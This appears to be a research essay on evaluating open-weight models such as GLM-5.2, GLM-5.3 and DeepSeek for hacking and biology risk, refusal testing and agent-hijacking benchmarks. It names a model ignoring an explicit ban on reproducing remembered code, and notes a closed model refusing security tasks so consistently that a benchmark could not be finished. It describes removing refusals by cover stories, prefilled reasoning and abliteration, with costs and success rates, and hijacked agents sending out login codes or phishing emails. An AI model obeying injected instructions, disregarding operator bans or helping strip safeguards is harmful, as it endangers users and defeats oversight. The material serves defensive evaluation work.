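| CAISI | Pooled hacking ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Pooled general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
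| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The choice of task explains much of the spread in lag estimates. UK AISI estimated GLM-5.2's lag at 4 months using short tasks and nearly 7 months using a long attack. Irregular found a similar pattern, with GLM-5.2 showing technical depth comparable to some closed models on short tasks but going off track in long scenarios. UK AISI puts less weight on the longer lag because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

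The estimates also cover different models. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, from June, while Epoch's hacking figure is for GLM-5.3, from August. Epoch's lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared in April. ExploitBench alone would put the lag at only about four months, because GLM-5.3's self-reported score of 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, since Z.ai and CAISI may have used different set-ups, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at writing exploits.

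CAISI's figures put open-weight models closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's show the reverse. This disagreement probably has more to do with which benchmarks each group pools than with any real change over the summer, and it's a good reason not to base policy on a difference of two months.

Even when the lag is short, the gap in capability can be large. In June, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on CAISI's hacking scale, but Mythos Preview, which was only two months older than GLM-5.2, had captured more than two and a half times as many ExploitBench flags. UK AISI therefore cautioned that its estimate of the lag couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched much of the jump in exploit writing by August. Defenders should probably plan for the shorter estimates,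 since being ready too early does much less harm than being ready too late.

### Hidden ability and borrowed answers

Elicitation means using better prompts, tools, budgets and tuning to get a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not optimise its set-up for them. It is difficult to know whether the underestimate was only slight without doing that optimisation.

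Under-elicitation is especially worrying for open-weight models because evaluators have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while attackers can keep improving the same weights for years. Attackers can remove the refusals that CAISI left in place, fine-tune the model on hacking, or connect it to newer tools. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss came closer than an ordinary test does to measuring what such attackers could achieve.

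Attackers can also afford many attempts. UK AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

But more tokens might not have helped GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. Better software around the model, such as a program that keeps notes and assigns subtasks, could fix a planning problem fairly easily. A missing skill would more likely require further training.

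Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs its researchers examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Pogorelec. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change by comparison, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had explicitly banned it from doing so.

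ExploitBench could have a similar problem, since the flaws it tests are public and models may have read about them in training. Private tests help check for this. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on. Irregular's scenarios are also private, so GLM-5.3's three successes there are less likely to come from memory.

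### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a way to complete it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded from K3's one success only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. That is still a serious capability, because many organisations are small and weakly defended.

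A good defender could change these results a lot. Models often get through long attacks by trial and error, and on a monitored network the third failed login might lead someone to disconnect the machine. A model that completes The Last Ones in one of ten attempts without a defender might never complete a defended version. Or it might learn to be more careful if carelessness led to detection, which a test without alarms can't show.

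Irregular's scenarios partly address this by including monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. GLM-5.3 and K3 each completed at least one scenario under those conditions, so their success doesn't depend entirely on undefended targets. But Irregular accepts that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a real organisation.

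In Irregular's hardest suite, FrontierCyber, models research vulnerabilities in real targets rather than simulated ones. GLM-5.2 and K3 both made relevant progress, but neither produced a verified success or demonstrated a security problem.

### Biology

There is much less public evidence about biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model could do badly on this test by confidently giving long, useless instructions. The results measure safeguards and provide very little evidence about what GLM-5.2 could help someone make.

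Its science scores are only slightly more informative. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, which CAISI ran using olympiad problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%. GLM-5.2 can clearly answer difficult science questions, but growing a pathogen also takes practical laboratory skill, and exam questions don't test whether a model can teach that skill to a beginner.

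A more direct test would give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and compare those who had the model's help with those who didn't. This is slow and expensive, and a positive result would be sensitive. Hacking scores can't replace this test. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that Z.ai trained to find software flaws to be good at virology.

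### Evidence from real attacks

Real attacks could show what simulations leave out. According to Irregular, language models have already contributed meaningfully to cyber operations. Experts mostly use them to work faster, while less skilled attackers rely on them for planning and troubleshooting. The second use is more worrying because it may let people carry out attacks they couldn't have managed before.

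An open-weight model's role in an attack is harder to establish than a closed model's. If the attacker uses a hosted service, the company may have logs of every request. If the attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, investigators have to work from whatever is left on the victim's network, unless they seize the machine. Even then, finding the model there wouldn't show that it carried out the break-in, because the suspect might have used it only to translate the ransom note.

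## Testing safeguards that a user can remove

A model that can write an exploit may still refuse to write one, so evaluators measure willingness separately from ability. They send the model requests it should refuse and count how often it helps. The count is a reasonable guide to how easily the public could misuse a closed model, but a much poorer one for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400.

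### What a refusal test counts

A refusal test needs a set of harmful requests and a way of grading the answers. CAISI's private cyber test has 30 requests covering planning attacks, writing exploits and malicious payloads, sabotage, and evading common defences. Each is a single message, so the test doesn't cover someone who works up to a harmful request over a long conversation. Many hacking tasks are just as useful to defenders, so refusing some of them would be a mistake if the purpose were unclear. CAISI therefore gave every request a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose.

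Other language models grade the answers, and the compliance rate is the share they mark as "fully compliant". CAISI measures this rate first with the plain requests and then with a jailbreak. It chooses the jailbreak that works best on each model from a set of 30 public ones, much as an attacker with a list from the internet might. A more patient attacker could try all 30 on a single request and would succeed at least as often, since a jailbreak that does badly overall may still work on that request.

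A model can also comply with a request without giving useful information. CAISI therefore scores detail separately, by measuring the percentage of relevant keywords for each question that appear in the answer. If a model accepts a request for malware and produces two vague paragraphs, the grader may count the answer as compliant, but the detail score will be low. A weakness of the detail score is that an answer with all the right terms and the wrong steps would do well.

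Thirty requests is a small sample, so a model that refused all of them could still have a true compliance rate as high as 12% on similar requests, based on the same kind of 95% interval used for the hacking results. At that rate, someone who kept asking could get many requests answered.

### GLM-5.2 and the stated purpose

GLM-5.2 did fairly well on this test. It refused most of the 30 requests, even with the best public jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Many jailbreaks force a model into an odd role or format, which probably makes any answer it gives worse.

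CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. These ask for a working exploit without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or its developer's safeguards blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, so a user can apparently get its help writing an exploit by not saying what the exploit is for.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

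Opus 4.7 may not have behaved better on every one of those tasks. A security team checking its own software may need the same exploit as a criminal, and a model that refuses both doesn't help the team. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, which are slow to install even ordinary updates. But he and Delangue disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model that complies, and a refusal rate doesn't measure that.

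GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. Jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed here too.

CAISI tested four American models, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. It added no such safeguards to GLM-5.2, because someone who self-hosts the model wouldn't have any. This is a fair comparison of what people can use, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. If Opus 4.8 didn't answer a biology question, the model itself might have refused, or a separate classifier might have blocked the answer. The four American models were also all closed. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, tested without filters, would have been a better check on whether the difference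 had anything to do with China.

### Why a prompt test gives only a lower bound

An attacker who can type prompts will look for the best prompt. An attacker who has the weights can use that same prompt or alter the model, whichever works better. So the second attacker always does at least as well as the first:

best result from prompts alone ≤ best result from prompts or altered weights

A prompt test estimates how much harmful help an attacker can get from a model without editing it. It puts no upper limit on what they can get by editing it, so a model could refuse every request under every known jailbreak and still comply with all of them after someone edits it. Being able to edit the model never leaves the attacker worse off, even if an edit damages it, because they can always go back to the original.

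Closed models have jailbreaks too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards for a wide range of requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch those models, while Z.ai can't patch copies of its models that users have already downloaded.

The value of a refusal test therefore depends on who holds the weights. Suppose a bank runs GLM-5.2 behind a chatbot for its customers. The customers can only send prompts, so CAISI's results are a reasonable estimate of what they could get out of the model. The bank can also add a filter such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Refusal rates should matter much more to a bank choosing a model than to a police force worried about criminals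 with their own servers.

### Taking the refusals out of GLM-5.3

Users can remove refusals in two main ways. They can train the model further on examples in which it complies, or they can use abliteration, which involves finding the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it. Neither method requires teaching the model anything about weapons or hacking. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from trillions of tokens. Refusal training usually comes later, and undoing it leaves most of that knowledge in place.

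Anthropic's September 2026 study of GLM-5.3 measured how well this works. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results for each method, with 50 runs apiece:

| Method | What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the attack is an authorised security exercise | A prompt | 64% | Tried, and Claude refused |
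| Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | Control of how the model runs | 92% | Not possible through the API |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | Not possible without the weights |

With 50 runs, a result of 64% is consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 77%. Even the low end is bad, because the method takes no technical skill and an attacker can try again. The second method works because a language model tends to continue a text in the direction the text has taken so far. Anyone who self-hosts a model can use this method without changing the weights.

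Fasano and colleagues also report that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But the table shows that only the cover story compared the two models' safeguards directly. The other two attacks failed because Anthropic doesn't give customers the access they require. Withholding that access helps prevent misuse, but Anthropic would lose this advantage if it published Claude's weights.

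The abliteration took about 2,200 processor-hours, and Anthropic estimates that a practiced team would need about 600, costing $1,200. GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the edit and 2–12% afterwards, while its scores on science questions did not fall. Those scores are only indirect evidence about whether the model's hacking skills also survived, but they rule out that the edit wrecked the model.

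Even $1,200 overstates the cost for most attackers, because only one person has to pay it. Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Running the model is a bigger obstacle. Its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, which an attacker has to rent or steal access to.

Vonk, who generally favours running models locally, points out that Anthropic's study describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and doesn't mention the two weeks that Z.ai spent on safety work before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI had taken that delay as a sign that Chinese practice was "becoming more sophisticated", according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The two accounts are compatible. Z.ai evidently trained the model to refuse, since it turned down over 90% of clearly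 harmful requests, but an inexpensive edit undid that training. GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to Anthropic's own products, and this commercial interest is a reason to be sceptical of how Anthropic describes the model. It matters less for the GLM-5.3 figures, because the weights are public and anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests.

The resulting damage is harder to estimate. On 6 October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate an attack, and investigators often can't tell which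 model an attacker used.

### Testing the worst case

An evaluator can instead modify the model first and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues called this method malicious fine-tuning. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in a coding environment. They then ran the usual capability tests on the modified models and compared the scores with those of other models.

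The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it offered at most a small increase in biological capability. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test of misuse than counting refusals because it measures what an attacker would end up with, though it doesn't give a true upper limit. OpenAI knows more about training models than nearly any criminal group, so its estimate probably overstated what attackers could do at the time of release, but that margin shrinks every year as tools and training methods improve.

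The choice of baseline also matters. Even if a developer's modified model is weaker than an existing closed one, a criminal may not be able to use the closed model without its safeguards. Comparing the modified model with other open-weight models avoids this problem, though that baseline changes as new ones are released.

Anthropic used part of the same approach in its study of GLM-5.3, removing the model's refusals and testing the result. The tests that Vonk describes did not include training the model to hack better. There may have been less to gain from such training because Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. A hostile user who downloads GLM-5.3 gets that training with it, much of which a hostile user of gpt-oss would have had to supply.

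Full worst-case training is expensive and takes skill that many outside evaluators lack. It also creates a dangerous model that they have to keep secure. Removing refusals is much cheaper, and a government testing body could easily afford $4,400. If CAISI ran its hacking and biology tests on both the original and an abliterated copy, it would learn whether refusals had been hiding any ability. It could also report how much work the removal took, which would be more useful to a defender than another jailbreak score.

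### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing refusals is so effective because the model still contains the hazardous knowledge. Developers can try to prevent this by filtering hazardous documents out of the data before training, so that an attacker who removes the refusals still can't get the information from the model. Casper and colleagues consider this more promising than trying to erase the knowledge later, because researchers have found it hard to remove what a model has already learned.

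Some of the best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker could still teach such a model the missing material, but would have to collect it and do much more training than abliteration needs.

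The models tested were small, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger, so the results may not apply to it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, and those that learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that the filter leaves in. A developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to train the model again from scratch.

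Search tools further weaken the protection that comes from filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. An agent with a web browser can search for what was filtered out, and so can its user. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't know what to look for. That could still be valuable, because biological safeguards are meant to stop, among others, novices who need the model to explain everything.

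The failed attempt with gpt-oss is the most direct evidence against relying on filtering in a large commercial model. Casper and colleagues think it shows that success may depend on the details of the filter. This is plausible, but supporters of a method would be likely to explain a failure this way.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. According to Casper and colleagues, it can produce lasting protection when it removes data about whole fields of science or engineering, but it doesn't seem to when it targets narrower scientific topics or simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. This makes sense for the tendencies, since a model can learn to answer harmful requests from far fewer examples than it needs to learn virology.

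Hacking is the most awkward case for filtering because finding a flaw to fix it requires much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. A developer that filtered out offensive hacking might well end up with a model that is poor at helping programmers. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. For now, the best evidence for filtering is in biology, but hacking is the dangerous ability that evaluators have demonstrated most clearly in open-weight models. A developer that followed the research closely could still have no good way to publish a model like GLM-5.3 without its ability to write exploits.

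Developers can also try to train a model after pretraining to resist later harmful fine-tuning. These defences have often turned out weaker than they first appeared. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested published defences and found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat them. The original tests had measured resistance to one way of fine-tuning the model, and attackers can choose another.

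Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them burdensome. If a defence raised the cost of removal from a few thousand dollars to a few million, most criminals could not afford it. But the defence would have to deter everyone who could afford it and was willing to share the modified model.

### Does it matter whose weights they are?

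Abliteration and fine-tuning do not depend on where a model comes from. People have made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed, and gpt-oss is an American model that OpenAI had tested unusually carefully. Casper and colleagues note that some demonstrations of safeguard removal have used closed models, through services that let customers fine-tune them. In those cases the developer can at least inspect the training data and close the account.

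Developers differ in how much protection they build into their models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time with attacks that required little skill, while GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. These differences matter to a company whose customers will be prompting the model, but far less to someone with the weights, who can reduce either model's safeguards to nearly the same level.

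For deliberate misuse, the important facts about an open-weight model are what it can do once someone has removed its refusals, how hard it would be to add capabilities it lacks, and whether an equally capable model is already available. An American release as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would raise the same problem. A rule against American companies using Chinese models would do little to prevent this misuse, because it probably wouldn't stop a ransomware gang that has already downloaded GLM-5.3.

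## Comparing models across countries

Simple jailbreaks worked far better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro than on GLM-5.2, although both models are Chinese. To test whether security differs by country, evaluators must compare models from several developers and rule out other explanations for any gap. The best-known comparison, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, was published on 30 September 2025 and covers models that are now old. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

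### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking, it solved over 20% more tasks.

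The security gaps were much wider. NIST's announcement gives them mostly as ratios, but press accounts of the full report add some absolute rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) includes figures for stolen login codes and political content, and *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) includes one for phishing emails.

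| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, average of all attacks | R1-0528: 12 times more likely to obey | "Frontier" models |
| Hijacked agent tries to send out two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% |
| Model answers malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Model repeats misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
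| The same, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

The absolute rates matter because "12 times more likely" could mean 60% against 5% or 0.6% against 0.05%. The actual rates are high enough to worry anyone who planned to give a DeepSeek agent access to email. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong's figures for V3.1 show a smaller gap in English, where it echoed about twice as many, and a gap of at least four times in Chinese.

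NIST's announcement does not give sample sizes, but the jailbreak gap is too wide to be due to chance. Even if CAISI had sent each side only 20 requests, and DeepSeek had answered 19 and the American models two, the 95% intervals would run from 75% to almost 100% for DeepSeek and from 1% to 32% for the American models. The English-language political gap, however, could easily be due to chance if there were 200 questions, since it would come to about ten answers against five.

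The announcement also doesn't name the American models behind each comparison. It refers to "U.S. frontier models" for hijacking and "U.S. reference models" for jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell whether either group includes gpt-oss, the only American model in the study with public weights. Ticong reports that CAISI ran all seven models from local weights. This can't be right for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose developers have not published the weights, so the other second-hand figures warrant some caution.

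### How a hijacking test works

Hijacking is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text, such as an incoming email, as one input. The model has to determine which parts to follow.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how to test for hijacking with AgentDojo, a public framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The evaluator gives an agent simulated tools, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account, and a legitimate user task, for example summarising the day's messages. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to do something else, such as emailing a login code to a stranger. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, the evaluator counts it as hijacked. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

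The result depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. In work that CAISI published in January 2025, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI and UK AISI staff then wrote new attacks for that model, using one set of user tasks to develop them and a separate set to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings that the staff had not used to develop it.

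Attackers can also try more than once. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so in some scenarios nearly every attempt must have failed. The average also counts all hijackings equally, although one of the five tasks was sending a harmless email and another was stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

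### GLM-5.2 on HijackEval

CAISI has since built a private hijacking benchmark called HijackEval, which it used on GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tests four attacker tasks through each of the three routes, for 12 combinations. It starts with 31 attacks published online. For each model and combination, it finds the most effective attack on a set of practice scenarios, then measures that attack on new ones. Scoring an attack on the same scenarios used to choose it would exaggerate its success, since it might have done best on them by luck.

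None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and recorded how the best attack's success rate rose as the system tried more candidates. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one attacker task and one route, with five runs per model, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

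GLM-5.2's result shows that not all Chinese models are easy to hijack. They may still be easier to hijack on average, since the other Chinese models did worse than GLM-5.2 and the American ones did better. CAISI used different tests in 2025 and 2026, so the results can't show how much Chinese models improved in between.

The 2025 evaluation could establish little about Chinese models in general, because all three models it tested came from DeepSeek and one of them, R1-0528, was an update of another, R1. The results are good evidence about DeepSeek's training in 2025. Less than a year later, a model from another Chinese developer resisted every public attack CAISI tried.

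### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Open-weight models should be compared with other open-weight models. At present most of the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so a gap between the two groups could come from openness or national origin. UK AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. UK AISI presents this lag as one between open and closed models, while CAISI plots it as one between China and the United States. The measurements can't show which description is correct.

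A fair comparison also requires testing both models with the same safeguards. Suppose a Chinese and an American developer train their models equally well, so that 20% of attacks succeed against each one. The American company sells its model only as a service and adds a filter that stops nine in ten of those remaining attacks. Testing the Chinese weights against the American service would show attack success rates of 20% and 2%, a difference due entirely to the filter.

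A model's age matters because developers have put a lot of work into resisting these attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the 81% result, was a leading American model at the start of 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that by August 2026, indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but comparing an old Chinese model with a new American one would probably be unfair because of the difference in age.

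Capability can distort a hijacking score in either direction. A weak agent may obey the attacker but fail to find the right file, which makes it look secure. A stronger agent may be better at recognising suspicious instructions, but also better at carrying out the ones it misses.

Models should also be compared with the same hosting and precision, since filters and compression can change how a model responds. Evaluators should put the same effort into attacking each model and test them in the same language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports a similar language effect in GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

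A comparison of two models, even perfectly matched ones, covers only two developers. To find an effect of nationality, evaluators would need to test models from several developers in each country and see a difference between countries that persisted across developers.

### How CAISI's studies measure up

CAISI, which NIST now lists as CAISSI, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Five of them meet these conditions to different degrees, including CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3.

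| Study | American open-weight model | Safeguards | Age and capability | Hosting and precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives it no separate security score | Downloaded weights against a group that included guarded services | R1 months older than GPT-5; best American model stronger | Closed models on their developers' systems |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | gpt-oss, on capability | No hijacking or jailbreak results | Released within months of gpt-oss | Same capability method as the DeepSeek study |
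| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None in the main results | No hijacking or jailbreak results | Matched on capability for the cost comparison | DeepSeek on CAISI's servers |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | None in the security tests | American filters off for capability, on for security | Includes closed models of similar and greater ability | GLM at 8 bits on CAISI's servers; American models through APIs |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None reported | American filters off | Mostly compared with stronger closed models | K3's hosting limited the tests |

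None of the five studies publishes a hijacking comparison between Chinese and American open-weight models in which the other conditions also match.

gpt-oss is a useful control for comparing capability because it is an open American model. CAISI's table for Kimi K2 Thinking includes eight benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them, including a software engineering test (54.8% to 42.6%), and lost only on the two hacking tests. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven. In 2025, the Chinese models trailed the best closed American models but were mostly ahead of this open one. This doesn't prove that Chinese developers are better at building open models, because gpt-oss is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has nearly six times as many parameters.

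Ticong reports that in the 2025 security tests, American models complied with 5–12% of jailbroken requests for phishing, malware and other restricted uses, compared with 95–100% for DeepSeek. The most useful number for explaining this gap would be gpt-oss's own score, because gpt-oss also comes without a service's filters. If its score is in the American range, openness can't explain the gap, and the most likely explanation would be that OpenAI trained its model much more thoroughly to refuse such requests than DeepSeek did. If the range covers only closed models, much of the gap could come from their filters.

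### When an unequal test is the right one

A company choosing between a closed American service and a Chinese model on its own servers needs to know how each will behave as the company would use it. Testing the service with its filters and the downloaded model without them shows this. Removing the service's filters would make the test fairer to the developers but less useful to the company, which would never run the service that way.

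A buyer who plans to add filters should test the downloaded model with them in place. The filters may close some of the gap at a price the buyer is willing to pay, but they may also block legitimate work, so the test should include ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

A government can't conclude from the same results that Chinese developers build less secure models. It can't conclude this from Fasano and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5.3 with safeguarded Claude models either.

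Unequal tests are also reasonable when deciding whether to ban a particular product. A government department deciding whether to allow DeepSeek's V3.1 has little need to know whether the model's weaknesses come from Chinese law, a small safety budget or a rushed release. The cause matters if the department extends the ban to every Chinese developer, because models from other Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2, may not share those weaknesses.

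### Criticism of the DeepSeek evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's 2025 report a "political hit piece disguised as science". He has an interest in how governments treat open models because he develops them, including Dolphin, which he describes as uncensored.

His complaint about the political framing is largely justified. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about other foreign developers, such as France's Mistral. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI was also following an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models.

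A political reason for choosing a subject doesn't make the measurements wrong, though. CAISI has published results that don't support Lutnick's message, including the 81% hijacking rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-5.2's resistance to public attacks. It also reversed its verdict on DeepSeek's costs. In 2025, it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on ability and price. Across the seven, V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

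Hartford also objects that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but he is right that it left out Llama and Mistral, and one American open model is a weak control. He adds that gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no test result. If he is right, CAISI could have shown this by reporting gpt-oss's jailbreak rate next to DeepSeek's in the headline.

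He reasonably asks how vulnerable older American models were, such as GPT-3 in 2020. If they had similar problems, DeepSeek's would look more like a stage that developers go through than a Chinese trait. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet result partly supports him. But a company choosing a model in September 2025 could buy GPT-5, so knowing that GPT-3 was worse would not have helped it choose.

The private benchmarks are harder to defend completely, because outsiders can't repeat them and have to trust an agency whose political leaders have openly taken a side. But no developer can have trained on them. V4 Pro looked about equal to two-month-old American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's set, which included unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI says it committed to that set in advance, which would have kept it from picking tests after seeing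 the results. It has also published its improved version of AgentDojo, so outsiders can run their own hijacking tests on the same open weights.

Hartford suggests that readers run DeepSeek locally with a network monitor and see that it sends no data. This is a fair answer to people who think the weights spy on their users, and NIST's announcement doesn't claim that CAISI found a backdoor. But Hartford's test doesn't address hijacking, which a chat session without tools would never reveal.

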